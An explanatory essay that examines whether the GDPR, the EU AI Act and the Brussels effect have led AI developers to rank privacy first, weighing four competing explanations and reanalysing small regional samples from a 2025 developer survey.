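# Do Regulations Shape AI Developers' Ethical Priorities? The GDPR, the Brussels Effect and the Evidence

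## The question and the laws behind it

Companies, governments and professional bodies have published dozens of lists of ethical principles for artificial intelligence. The lists overlap heavily, sharing principles such as privacy, fairness, transparency, accountability and safety. When researchers have asked the people who build AI systems which of these matter most, the usual answer is privacy. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people working in industry. Four of those studies compared the principles with one another, and privacy came first in all four.

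European developers in the reviewed studies often attribute their familiarity with privacy to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the handling of personal data since May 2018. A simple interpretation is that a binding law changed what developers care about. If that is true, it matters beyond privacy, because the EU passed a law on AI itself, the AI Act, in 2024, and European rules often shape business outside the EU.

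It is safer to say that privacy ranks near the top of developers' ethical priorities than that it ranks first. *AI Ethics* (2022), a survey of 99 practitioners and lawmakers from twenty countries, found that privacy shared the top spot with transparency and accountability. In *AI Where It Matters* (2025), developers picked five of eight principles for the AI tools that help them with their own work. Of these developers, 85% chose reliability and safety, and 77% chose privacy and security. They answered as users of AI, which may account for some of the difference.

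Europeans mostly credit the GDPR with their knowledge of privacy, but the evidence that they rank privacy above fairness is separate and comes largely from different studies. Deng and colleagues note that this ranking fits with the strong influence of privacy regulation. That is a reasonable reading, but none of the four rankings tested it.

### Four things a law might change

Suppose a company makes customer-service software for online shops. It has stored three years of shoppers' messages, and a team wants to train a model on them to draft replies. A privacy law could affect the team's developers in at least four ways.

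Regulation could change what developers know. A developer who knows the privacy principle can say roughly what it requires, for instance that a company shouldn't gather more personal data than it needs. Developers can learn this in a training course, and a questionnaire can measure whether they have. For *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025) asked 414 people in 43 countries how familiar they were with AI ethics principles.

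Regulation could change ethical salience, meaning how readily a developer notices that a design choice raises an ethical issue. Two developers who know equally much about privacy might look at the same table of customer messages and notice different things. One sees rows of text. The other sees that a shopper mentioned chemotherapy to explain a late return, and that she wrote in to get a refund, unaware that her message might be used to train a model.

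Regulation could change ethical priority, the weight a developer gives one principle relative to others when they compete. Suppose the team wants to check whether the model writes worse replies to shoppers from ethnic minorities. This requires data on ethnicity, which the company doesn't have and a cautious designer would rather not collect. A developer who collects it puts fairness ahead of privacy in this case, and one who refuses puts privacy first.

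Or it could change conduct: what the training set actually contains on the day training starts.

Any of these can be present without the others. The team might strip out every name only because a company lawyer blocked the project, and think the exercise silly. Or it might care a great deal about privacy but train on the raw messages to meet a deadline. Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025), in *We are not Future-ready*, interviewed 25 AI developers based in Europe, where the GDPR had applied for seven years. The developers knew of the proposed safeguards against privacy risks in AI but reported that hardly anyone used them. Twenty-five interviews are too few to show how common this is across the industry, but they are enough to show that knowing about a safeguard doesn't guarantee using it.

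Deng and colleagues make similar distinctions using different terms. They use "awareness" to mean recognising that a principle exists and matters to the organisation, "knowledge" to mean the practical skill to act on it, and "attitudes" to cover how much people value it against competing aims, including speed to market and model accuracy. They find that awareness has grown a lot since 2019, but that many studies report no matching growth in skill or day-to-day priority. So a study showing that the GDPR made developers aware of privacy would leave most of the question unanswered.

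### What the GDPR asks of a developer

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, which would include nearly all of the shoppers' messages. The law places its duties on the "controller", the body that decides why and how to process the data, and on any "processor" that handles data on the controller's behalf. An employed engineer is normally neither, so the duties reach the engineer indirectly, through tickets, review forms and the occasional veto from the legal department.

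Most of them would apply to the team's project. It first needs a lawful basis. Of the six listed in Article 6, the realistic candidates here are the shoppers' consent or the company's "legitimate interests", which the company must weigh against the shoppers' interests. The chemotherapy message is even harder to justify, because Article 9 forbids most processing of health data without explicit consent or another listed exception.

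Purpose limitation allows a company to use data only for the purposes it collected them for, or for compatible ones. IDPC's *Data Protection Principles*, from Malta's data protection authority, reproduces the wording that data must be "collected for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". Shoppers wrote in about parcels and refunds, so training a model on their messages is a new purpose. The company has to argue that it is compatible with the old one or ask the shoppers for permission. Data minimisation, in the same list, restricts data to what is "necessary" for the purpose. This conflicts with a common instinct in machine learning to keep every field in case it improves the model.

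Article 25 requires data protection by design, which means building in safeguards from the earliest stage of development. EUR-Lex's *General data protection regulation (GDPR)*, the EU's official summary, mentions encryption and pseudonymisation, which means replacing identifying fields with artificial identifiers. A customer number is easy to pseudonymise, but free text is much harder because names and illnesses appear within sentences.

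Before starting any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the company must also analyse those risks in a written impact assessment. If the team later lets the model make decisions by itself, Article 22 becomes relevant. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* explains that people have a right not to be subject to a decision made without human involvement that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are explicit consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by law. Refusing someone credit is probably significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but refusing a ten-euro refund probably isn't.

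A company that breaches the GDPR's basic principles, its lawful-basis rules or people's rights can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €400 million. The ceiling is half as high for failures in data protection by design or impact assessments.

Some of these duties require considerable judgement. To decide what is "necessary" for a reply-drafting model, a developer has to look at the messages and think about the people who wrote them, and that work could plausibly change what the developer notices. Other duties end in a document that one person writes and nobody else reads. We can't tell from the statute alone which experience is typical. The text may also change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, which the law firm Osborne Clarke has marked up in *General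 Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025). All the surveys and interviews above predate that proposal.

### What the AI Act adds

The GDPR applies to AI only where personal data are involved. The AI Act applies to AI systems as products, and its requirements are stricter for systems that pose more risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk.

| Risk level | Examples | What the law does |
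|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work; scraping the internet to build face databases | Bans the practice |
| High | Sorting job applications; scoring exams; deciding who gets a loan | Requires risk management, documentation, human oversight and tests of accuracy, among other things |
| Limited | Chatbots; AI-generated images | Requires disclosure that a machine is involved |
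| Minimal | Spam filters | Adds no duties |

Eight of the nine bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, which covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, has applied since December 2026. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The reply-drafting model would probably be in the limited-risk tier, while much the same technology would be in the high-risk tier if used on job applications.

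The Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products. They must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

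The Act applies well beyond the EU. Article 2, available in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, covers any provider that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers providers and users of AI systems in other countries if the system's output is used in the EU. For example, the Act covers a Texas firm that uses AI to screen job applicants for a client in Lisbon.

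Article 4 of the Act originally obliged companies to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", which comes close to legislating what people know. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law passed in July, requires companies only to take measures to support literacy, because the stricter version had proved a burden, particularly for smaller firms.

The same amendment deals with the conflict over ethnicity data. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and with strict safeguards. The European Union has now extended that permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, where strictly necessary. On this narrow point, the law allows fairness to outweigh privacy in some cases. A developer who learned from the GDPR to avoid sensitive data would have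 to learn when the law permits using it to address bias.

### The Brussels effect

This would explain why a developer in Canada or Brazil puts privacy first only if European law influences companies outside Europe. The best-known account of how it does so is *The Brussels Effect*, a law-review article by Anu Bradford (2012), a Columbia law professor who expanded it into a book in 2020. Bradford argues that the EU can set rules for the world without treaties or threats because companies find it cheaper to follow the European rule everywhere.

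This only works under five conditions, which Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, sets out with examples:

- The market must be large enough that companies can't afford to leave it. American carmakers sold almost no cars in the EU, so its rules on recycling old vehicles barely affected them. Japanese and Korean makers, who sold plenty, adapted.
- The regulator needs the capacity to write detailed rules and to punish or shut out companies that break them.
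- The rules must be strict. A company that meets the strictest standard usually meets the laxer ones too, so only the strictest can spread this way.
- The targets must be inelastic, meaning that they can't move to escape the rule. European consumers stay in Europe. Capital doesn't have to, and a heavy tax on financial trades might simply push the trading elsewhere.
- The product or practice must be non-divisible: running separate versions for different markets is illegal, technically impossible or too expensive. Companies can easily pay different minimum wages in different countries, so European labour law stays in Europe.

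Privacy is one of the main examples of non-divisibility in Bradford's article. Under the EU's pre-GDPR privacy rules, Google had trouble separating its European data from the rest, so it adjusted its global operations to the European standard. Bradford also warns that better technology might one day make such separation easy, which would weaken the effect.

The first four conditions allow the EU to regulate foreign companies that serve Europeans, and the last helps explain why those companies might follow EU rules elsewhere too. The GDPR binds a company anywhere in the world that offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. An American firm that deletes a Berlin customer's data on request is obeying the law. If it chooses to do the same for a customer in Ohio, that is the *de facto* Brussels effect. The *de jure* effect is when other governments pass laws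 modelled on the European one. The *de facto* effect can lead to the *de jure* effect, because companies that have already paid to comply have a reason to lobby at home for the same rules, so that their domestic competitors pay as well. According to Bradford, though, other governments often don't change their laws, even as much of global business follows EU rules. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, gives California's 2018 privacy act and Brazil's data protection law as examples of legislation that the GDPR inspired.

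Researchers disagree about whether the AI Act will influence other countries as much as the GDPR has. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected parts of the draft law to produce both forms of the effect. A company that wants compliant and non-compliant versions of an AI system may have to split them early in development and maintain both, which is expensive. They thought the effect was likely for medical devices and less likely for credit scoring, since credit markets are more regional. Crum is more doubtful, because privacy was a well-understood problem with decades of law behind it, whereas the risks of AI are still uncertain, and the AI market may not come to be dominated by a few giants as the internet was. On this view, other countries will borrow selectively from the Act, and the EU will borrow from them in turn.

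Both sides of that dispute are talking about companies and governments, and the theory doesn't address what engineers think. Bradford calls the companies' behaviour "reluctant emulation" because they would often prefer a different rule, but comply since leaving the European market would cost more. A firm could apply the GDPR to all its customers worldwide even if everyone who works there considers it a nuisance.

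For the Brussels effect to lead developers to rank privacy first, a company must also turn the rule into work that its developers actually see, and they must come to treat that work as a matter of right and wrong. Either step can fail. Siegmann and Anderljung come close to this claim when they suggest that the details of EU law could influence how people around the world conceive of "trustworthy AI", but they were forecasting a field's ideas before the AI Act existed. The cases behind the Brussels effect itself, from chemical recipes to blocked mergers, show what companies did and would look the same whether or not any employee had changed their mind.

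## Four explanations and what each predicts

If developers rank privacy first in a survey, the GDPR may have changed their priorities, but three other explanations could produce the same answers. European culture might have produced both the privacy laws and developers who care about privacy. Customers and managers might decide what developers focus on, with or without a law. Or the law might have changed little besides the paperwork and the vocabulary.

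### Law shapes priorities

The argument that law shapes developers' priorities starts with the risk of a large fine, which gives a company reason to hire privacy staff, train its engineers and review designs before launch. In the company that makes software for online shops, a reviewer now asks every project team why it needs three years of messages. By the fifth project, the developers raise the question before the reviewer does. Ethical salience has increased, and some of the developers may come to care about the issue for its own sake.

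The first steps in this chain are the easiest to believe. ProMarket, an economics publication, reports that a professional association profiled 51 vendors of privacy-compliance technology in 2017, as companies prepared for the GDPR, and 192 a year later. Money was going into compliance, but whether it affected any developer's judgement is much less clear, because software that fills in a form automatically also spares people from thinking about it.

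Law could also change priorities without fines. Legal scholars call this the expressive theory of law, and Sunstein (1996), in *On the Expressive Function of Law*, describes it as law "making statements" instead of controlling behaviour directly. The University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?* summarises two ways this can work, both identified by the law professor Richard McAdams. The first is coordination. Drivers obey a one-way sign even when no police are around, because they expect oncoming cars. The second is information. People learn from a smoking ban that disapproval of smoking has grown, or that lawmakers now think smoke is more harmful than they used to. Non-smokers then complain more readily, and smokers expect those complaints.

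The coordination explanation fits privacy poorly. It works only if the parties have a common incentive to coordinate, as *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* specifies, and a developer who stores too much data doesn't create a clash that both sides want to avoid. The information explanation fits better, because a developer who learns that the EU forbids most processing of health data also learns that many people find such processing objectionable.

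The economic version of the theory specifies more exactly when a law can work by announcement alone. Cooter (1998), in *Expressive Law and Economics*, assumes that the payoff from doing right depends on how many others do right. Confronting a smoker, for example, is less risky when few people in the building smoke. There can then be two stable states, one where everybody does right and one where everybody does wrong, with a tipping point between them. In one of Cooter's examples, the tipping point is 75% doing right. If a new law gets more people than that to do right at once, the rest follow, and the norm then sustains itself without enforcement. Otherwise, everyone drifts back to doing wrong. In another example, the law has to get only 31% to do right, but a quarter of people go on doing wrong, and only enforcement can reduce that share. These percentages are illustrations, and Cooter warns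 that lawmakers seldom know the real tipping point.

The tipping model might describe development teams. A lone engineer who objects to hoarding data is seen as a nuisance when everyone else does it, but once most of the team deletes what it doesn't need, anyone who still hoards has to explain why. In this model, each person acts in their own interest given what the others are doing, so a whole team could go from hoarding to deleting without any change in its ethical priorities.

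Cooter has a stricter test for values. People have internalised a norm when they will uphold it even if they lose more than they gain by doing so. A developer passes the test by dropping a column of birth dates even though this makes the model worse and delays the launch, and nobody would have checked.

Cooter argues that legal penalties can produce even this. Without contract law, a dishonest trader gains more now than they lose later, when others learn of the dishonesty. Once courts enforce contracts, the later loss outweighs the gain and honesty becomes more profitable. Since people can partly see each other's character, a trader who becomes sincerely honest also attracts better opportunities. The change leaves the trader better off by both their old values and their new ones, which Cooter calls a "Pareto self-improvement".

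The argument has a gap when applied to privacy, because the GDPR's fines fall on the company. An engineer who keeps an unnecessary column of data enjoys the better model (*b*) but bears little of the later loss (*c*) unless the employer passes it on through performance reviews or promotions. Even for citizens in general, Cooter concludes in *Do Good Laws Make Good Citizens?* that a state can express values and deter wrongdoing more easily than it can get people to internalise anything. The economist Rasmusen, reviewing McAdams's book alongside a more sceptical one by Frederick Schauer, thinks that most of law's distinctive effect still comes from coercion.

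Law might also make people care less. Cooter warns that laws which impose irrelevant duties, or ask more than people can do, breed cynicism, and that in special circumstances law can "crowd out" morality. For example, a developer who once wondered whether the shopper with cancer would mind might now wonder only whether the legal department has signed the form. Cooter gives the idea a single sentence, which is not evidence that the GDPR has had this effect. One test would be how developers treat data the law doesn't cover, such as properly anonymised records. They should become more careful with it if the law builds a moral habit, and less careful if the law crowds morality out.

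### Culture comes first

A society that already valued privacy would both pass strict privacy laws and raise developers who rank privacy first. Strict laws and developers' priorities would then be correlated even if the laws had no effect on those priorities.

*The Two Western Cultures of Privacy* (Whitman, 2004) makes the fullest argument for old cultural roots, comparing France and Germany with the United States. Whitman argues that continental Europeans treat privacy as a matter of dignity. In their view, people should control how others see them, and the main threat comes from the media and anyone else who collects and spreads information. Americans treat privacy as a matter of liberty, threatened mainly by the state and strongest inside the home. Whitman had seen Europeans become visibly angry on learning that American merchants could look up the full credit history of customers who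 had never missed a payment. In France at the time, lenders could consult only a register of people who had defaulted. A French court also found that a shop had violated its workers' dignity by making them show receipts for goods they took home.

Whitman traces this attitude to the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when courts on the Continent protected the honour of aristocrats and hardly anyone else. Over the next two hundred years, that protection spread to people of lower status, until even prisoners had some claim to it. If that history is right, a regulation from 2016 can't have created the concern. Whitman calls privacy law "the product of local social anxieties and local ideals". In this tradition, people also can't simply sell their dignity, so a customer's consent to the sale of personal data carries limited weight. An engineer brought up in this tradition might recoil from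 training a model on the chemotherapy message even if they had never heard of Article 9.

This doesn't mean that Europeans care more about privacy overall. Whitman cites a study that found phone-tapping in France and Germany at ten to thirty times the American rate, and points out that German residents must register with the police. The two cultures worry about different intrusions. If an American and a German developer both rank privacy first, the American may be thinking of government access and the German of advertisers, but their answers will look the same on a questionnaire that offers only the word "privacy". Basu, a legal scholar at Leeds, argues that every culture has forms of privacy, so we can't assume that countries outside the West lack their own.

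Whitman also allows that law can shape values. He says people have "juridified intuitions", meaning that their sense of what is shocking partly reflects the laws they grew up with. On his account, the French care about honour partly because their courts protected it for three centuries. The article's evidence is mostly statutes, court rulings and etiquette guides. These show that legal traditions differ, but they can't show how much of a developer's priorities comes from upbringing and how much from eight years of GDPR training.

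### Markets and employers decide

Another explanation is that developers' priorities follow pressure from clients, app stores, customers and managers, and that a law matters only if it changes those pressures. Developers rarely choose their own tasks. A client can refuse to buy a product that leaks data, an app store can reject it, and a scandal can drive customers away. A manager can thank an engineer for spending a week on deletion routines or tell them off for missing the deadline.

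Cooter's argument about character applies here even without a law. In one example, a worker joins a religious sect that values hard work. Employers expect more effort from such a worker and offer better jobs, so sincere conversion benefits the worker. Similarly, a firm that sells software to hospitals should value an engineer who can't stand careless handling of patient records, because that engineer needs less supervision. At an advertising company, an engineer who loves collecting data may do better.

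Social psychology also lends some support. In *Expressive Law, Social Norms, and Social Groups*, Nadler (2017) argues that how people respond to a legal demand usually depends on the groups they feel committed to. For a developer, the immediate group is the team, and a team that treats the privacy officer as a joke will probably pass that attitude on to new members.

Employers can also change the priorities of people who start out caring about privacy. In an interview with TeachPrivacy, a privacy-training firm, the law professor Ari Waldman attributed the trouble with corporate privacy programmes to corporate structures that "co-opt" the staff, rather than to bad people.

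This explanation is hard to tell apart from the first. A client in Munich that makes its software supplier sign a data-protection contract is exerting market pressure, but the GDPR requires the contract. The employer explanation differs from the first only where the pressure would exist without the law, or where companies under the same law behave differently. It predicts that firms in one city will differ widely and that developers' priorities will shift when they change jobs. But firms may also differ because those known for privacy attract developers who already care about it (a composition effect), so a good test would have to follow the same developers from one job to the next.

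### Law yields symbolic compliance

According to the last explanation, law changes companies but probably doesn't change what they build. This idea comes from research on workplace discrimination. *Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) starts from the fact that virtually all American companies have adopted anti-discrimination policies since the Civil Rights Act of 1964, yet women and minorities remain underrepresented. This alone doesn't show that the policies are useless, since representation might have been worse without them. Edelman tries to explain how they could be useless with a theory of "legal endogeneity", in which the companies that a law is supposed to govern end up defining what it means.

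Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, applies the theory to privacy law, including the GDPR. The process begins with a duty that is vague, like data protection by design, or procedural, like the impact assessment. Lawyers, compliance staff and outside consultants decide what the duty requires of, for example, a team training a model on customer messages. They tend to focus on the company's risk of a lawsuit or an investigation and lose sight of the customer's risk of exposure, so they produce things that lower the company's risk. Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) lists Waldman's examples: privacy policies, impact assessments, trainings, audits and paper trails. As more firms adopt these, having them comes to look like obeying the law, and judges and regulators finally accept them as proof of compliance.

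Evidence for that final step comes from American employment cases. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found in *When organizations rule* that grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies first became symbols of compliance inside organisations and later influenced judges' idea of compliance. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* analysed a representative sample of federal opinions from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act and found that employers did much better when judges treated the mere existence of such structures as a sign of fair treatment. Some of those employers may have had stronger cases anyway. The findings also may not apply to European data protection authorities, which, unlike an American judge in a discrimination suit, can open their own investigations and demand to see the system.

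In Edelman's theory, three conditions favour symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of results, and intermediaries who interpret the law for everyone else. A duty to adopt "appropriate" safeguards meets all three, while a company rule to delete messages after two years meets hardly any, because anyone with access to the database can check it. So a single law could change what a company stores but have very little effect on how it designs products.

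Waldman's reading has critics. Axios quotes another interviewee who calls it "a false conclusion" that assessments don't work. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) asks when symbolic structures might be effective, and *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) argues that letting managers interpret the law isn't always harmful. An empty form can become meaningful if an engineer takes it seriously, and interviews and workplace studies can show how often that happens.

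This theory is the hardest to test with surveys. Waldman told TeachPrivacy that technology companies habituate their workers into "performing privacy" in ways that seem protective but aren't. Workers trained this way could rank privacy first without lying, because they would sincerely believe that they put it first every day by completing the training module and ticking the box. This explanation and the first one therefore both predict high privacy rankings in surveys.

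### Four situations that could separate them

The explanations come apart when circumstances change. The table gives the simplest version of each prediction.

| What happens | Law shapes priorities | Culture comes first | Markets and employers decide | Law yields symbolic compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A privacy law takes effect | Salience and priority rise, most among developers who do the required work | Little changes, because priorities were already high | Priorities change only in firms whose clients or managers start to ask | Policies and job titles multiply; the stored data stay much the same |
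| A different culture borrows the law | Priorities move towards European ones | Priorities stay local | Developers at exporters and suppliers to big clients change first | The forms arrive quickly and the products barely change |
| The government relaxes the law | Priorities fade slowly, or persist if the norm has tipped | Nothing changes | Priorities fall as budgets do, unless clients keep asking | The forms disappear; the products stay as they were |
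| A firm can serve EU users separately | Developers on the EU version come to care more than colleagues on the other | Upbringing predicts priorities better than the product does | Each team follows its own customers | The EU version has thicker files and similar data practices |

The first row could be tested by comparing developers before and after May 2018, but companies were already buying compliance tools in 2017, so a real effect could have begun before the law applied. A jump in 2018 wouldn't prove that the law caused it either, because growing public worry about data could have produced both. The GDPR's principle also wasn't new. Whitman describes a 1995 EU directive that already restricted companies to collecting consumer data for limited purposes and limited times. If European developers began to care only around 2018, the bigger fines and the new reviews are likelier causes than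 the principle, though publicity around the GDPR may have introduced it to people who had never heard it.

Borrowed laws better separate the effects of law and culture, but only if the law succeeds. Whitman holds that a law won't work unless people see it as embodying their society's basic commitments. Cooter, from the other camp, similarly holds that law earns respect by tracking morality. Both would therefore expect a law that offends local values to fail. If a borrowed law did change priorities in a country with a different tradition, that would count against the culture explanation, unless the country was already moving that way when it chose to borrow the law.

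Scholars can disagree about whether a law was borrowed. American policymakers introduced more than fifty proposals for comprehensive privacy laws in three years, most of them similar. Waldman, in *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, challenges the conventional view that precedents such as the GDPR explain the similarity. If the proposals grew out of companies' existing compliance routines, passing one would change little inside those companies, and researchers who treated it as a European import would be measuring the wrong thing.

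A weakness of the first explanation is that it can fit nearly any result of relaxing a law. If the law established a self-sustaining norm, good behaviour should continue without it. If the law worked through yearly training, the effect should fade as trained staff leave. If it worked by informing people of public disapproval, repeal might suggest that the public now disapproves less, and concern might drop at once. If legal duties crowded out moral ones, concern could end up lower than before the law existed. A repeal can therefore test this explanation only if researchers specify the mechanism in advance.

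The last row describes the most promising comparison, at least in theory. Two teams in one office, hired the same way, work on the same product, one for European users and one for everyone else. Culture is roughly the same for both, so a difference that emerged over a year or two would point to the law or to the customers. Reverse causation could still bias the comparison if managers put their most privacy-minded people on the European version. Researchers would also need to look at the data each team keeps, because symbolic compliance would also produce a difference in what the developers report.

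### Where they are compatible

Most of these predictions conflict only if we treat each explanation as complete. Law reaches engineers through their employers, so the first and third explanations are often two parts of one chain. The first and fourth can both hold within a single firm. Suppose the company behind the shop software deletes old messages on schedule because its largest client audits the database and the GDPR lets that client insist. Its developers have come to think that deleting them is the decent thing to do. But nobody has opened the impact assessment for the reply-drafting model since a consultant delivered it.

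An explanation that combines law and culture is hard to test. If intuitions reflect the laws people grew up with, as Whitman believes, part of what a researcher in 2026 records as culture is the result of earlier law. A comparison that holds culture constant will then miss what older privacy laws contributed and can at best measure what newer ones have added.

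## Surveys of developers in different countries

If the GDPR led developers to put privacy first, developers in Europe should do so more than developers elsewhere. One way to check is to give people in many countries the same questionnaire, as Baldwin and colleagues did with 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024.

Two-thirds of the 414 participants (276) came through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They had to speak fluent English, know common programming languages, work in a software-related industry and use AI tools at least once a week. The other 138 came from Reddit, LinkedIn, Hugging Face and similar sites, where the researchers asked for at least two years' experience of AI development or research. The researchers discarded more than half of the 356 responses from these sites. Many people hadn't finished the survey, and others had taken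 less than three minutes, duplicated someone else's answers or apparently used a chatbot to write them. The consent form mentioned AI practices but not ethics, so that the survey wouldn't mainly attract people who already cared about ethics.

Of the participants, 201 worked in North America and 118 in Europe. The remaining 95 worked elsewhere, mostly in Africa and Latin America, or gave no location. The regional results come from the participants who had experience developing AI, about three-quarters of the whole sample.

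Participants rated their familiarity with nine principles on a five-point scale. The principles included privacy, fairness, transparency, "democracy and rule of law" and environmental responsibility. Participants also rated their familiarity with eight government initiatives on AI, including the AI Act. Those with AI experience then said which principles they consider in their development work and how often they consider ethics.

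None of these questions requires developers to choose between principles. A developer can claim to be extremely familiar with all nine and to consider each of them daily. The answers are therefore some evidence of what developers know, or think they know, but much weaker evidence of which principle they would give up for another.

Privacy was the principle that people with AI experience were most familiar with and most often said they considered at work. Among them, 92.3% were at least somewhat familiar with it, compared with 75.7% for democracy and the rule of law, the least familiar principle. Europeans said they considered privacy more than people elsewhere did. But on average, Europeans were the least familiar with every other principle, and they were only as familiar with privacy as North Americans were.

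This is roughly the pattern we would expect if the GDPR made developers more aware of privacy but had no effect on their knowledge of other principles. But Baldwin and colleagues attribute Europeans' attention to privacy partly to the GDPR, and suggest that Europeans know less about the other principles because the AI Act has made them cautious about implementing those principles. If European law can explain both high and low scores, neither is much evidence that the law has an effect.

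Another possibility is that people in different countries use rating scales differently. If Europeans rated every principle half a point lower than North Americans who cared about it equally, then equal privacy scores would mean that Europeans cared more about privacy. Researchers could correct for this by comparing each person's privacy score with their average score on the other eight principles. Baldwin and colleagues don't report that comparison, but they have published all the responses, so others could make it.

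Chance could also explain the differences between regions. The difference in average familiarity has a p-value of 0.01, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear in about one in a hundred surveys if region made no difference. This is below the usual significance threshold of 0.05, but about one of the sixteen planned tests would pass that threshold by chance, so the researchers set a stricter one of 0.0031. Only the gender difference met it, with women more familiar with the principles than men. The paper gives no test for the claim most relevant here, that Europeans consider privacy more in their work.

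European developers also said they considered democracy and the rule of law more than developers elsewhere did. The GDPR requires very little of developers on that subject, so political culture or the publicity around the AI Act may have contributed too.

### The 32 requirements analysts

The most striking regional result comes from requirements analysts, who specify what a system must do before anyone builds it. At the company that makes software for online shops, an analyst might specify that the system must delete messages after two years.

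Baldwin and colleagues asked the analysts which principles they prioritise when defining requirements for AI. Privacy was named most often in Europe (by 88.89%) and North America (66.67%). Elsewhere it came third, behind democracy and the rule of law (62.5%) and preventing harm (50%). The paper suggests that existing regulation may explain the difference, and mentions the GDPR, California's privacy act and the AI Act.

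These percentages describe very few people. For example, 88.89% is eight people out of nine. The survey included 39 analysts with AI experience, and only groups of 9, 15 and 8 fit all the published percentages without exceeding that total. These groups total 32 people, so the other seven presumably skipped the question or gave no location.

| Region | Analysts | Named privacy | Named transparency |
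|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| North America | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Elsewhere | 8 | 3 at most | 2 |

The percentages within each region add up to more than 100, so analysts could evidently name several principles. Eight of the nine Europeans included privacy among their priorities, but we don't know how many would have chosen it over fairness.

The paper reports no test of the gap between Europe and North America, so the calculation below is ours. We used Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups because it counts the possible outcomes instead of relying on an approximation.

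The two regions had 24 analysts between them, nine of them European. Eighteen of the 24 named privacy and six didn't. If region makes no difference, those six are a random draw from the 24. Of the 134,596 ways to draw six people from 24, 32,032 (24%) include at most one European, as in the actual survey. The two-sided test also counts outcomes that are at least as unlikely in the opposite direction, where four or more of the six are European. This brings the p-value to about 0.35.

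Even if European and North American analysts had identical priorities, a result at least this unusual would occur about one time in three. If just one more European had left out privacy, Europe's share would have fallen to 78% and the gap would have halved.

The groups were so small that the survey would probably have missed a real difference of this size, so the result doesn't show that the regions are the same. We estimate that researchers would need about 60 analysts in each region to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference.

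The gap between the Europeans and the analysts from the rest of the world is larger. Its p-value is about 0.05 if three of those eight analysts named privacy. This is still weak evidence, because nine principles and three pairs of regions allow 27 such comparisons, and chance alone could easily produce a gap this large in one of them. The eight analysts are also a poor sample of people working without privacy regulation, since many countries in Africa and Latin America have laws that resemble the GDPR.

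In the same survey, 86.7% of managers outside Europe and North America said their company regularly audits its AI systems for ethical compliance, compared with about half of managers overall. If regulation drives ethical practice, managers in Europe and North America, whose laws the paper credits, should probably report more auditing than managers elsewhere. But the 86.7% figure seems to rest on only 15 people, so it deserves the same scepticism as the analysts' answers.

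### What goes with knowing the AI Act

Baldwin and colleagues also looked for characteristics that predict familiarity with ethics. They started with 141 possible predictors, including age, employer, location, software tools and opinions about regulation, and used a method called LASSO to drop those that added little. They then estimated the strength of the remaining predictors with an ordinary regression.

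Nine predictors remained in the model for average familiarity with the nine principles. Familiarity with the AI Act had the largest coefficient. If two developers are alike on the other eight predictors but one is a standard deviation more familiar with the Act, that developer's expected score is 0.154 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5. The paper's text gives this as 15.39%, but the coefficient is in points, not percent. Its standard error of 0.074 implies a plausible range from about 0.01 to 0.30, which is probably too narrow because the predictors were chosen partly using the same people's answers.

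A second model predicts how often developers consider ethics in their work, from never to always. Its three predictors are familiarity with the principles (0.281), a favourable view of regulation (0.226) and familiarity with the US executive order on safe AI (0.210). The AI Act isn't among them. President Biden signed the executive order in October 2023, and it consisted mostly of instructions to federal agencies. Few of the developers surveyed can have had any duties under it, so it seems an unlikely cause of how often they consider ethics.

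The two models probably reflect a general interest in AI policy that goes along with a general interest in ethics. People who follow one AI policy tend to follow others, and when predictors overlap like this, LASSO often keeps one and drops the rest because of small differences in the data. The results therefore don't show that the American order matters and the European law doesn't.

An interest in ethics may also lead developers to learn about the law. Imagine two developers at the shop-software company. One learns the ethical principles in a compulsory course on the AI Act. The other is troubled by the chemotherapy message, spends a few evenings reading about AI ethics and comes across the AI Act along the way. Both tick "extremely familiar" for the law and for the principles. Only the first learned about ethics because of the law, but researchers can't distinguish that from reverse causation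 using a questionnaire that people fill in once.

Some of the paper's models test the same link in opposite directions. In one model, a favourable view of regulation predicts how often developers consider ethics, and in another the prediction runs the other way (0.333). Both results can be correct, but neither establishes what caused the association.

The model for familiarity with government initiatives also suggests why a predictor may not be a cause. Its strongest predictors were using Google Cloud AI (0.251) and using LangChain (0.240), a toolkit for building applications on language models. Developers at companies that do a lot of AI work probably come across both these tools and AI policy. These companies may also send their staff on ethics courses, which would link the AI Act with ethical principles even if neither affected the other.

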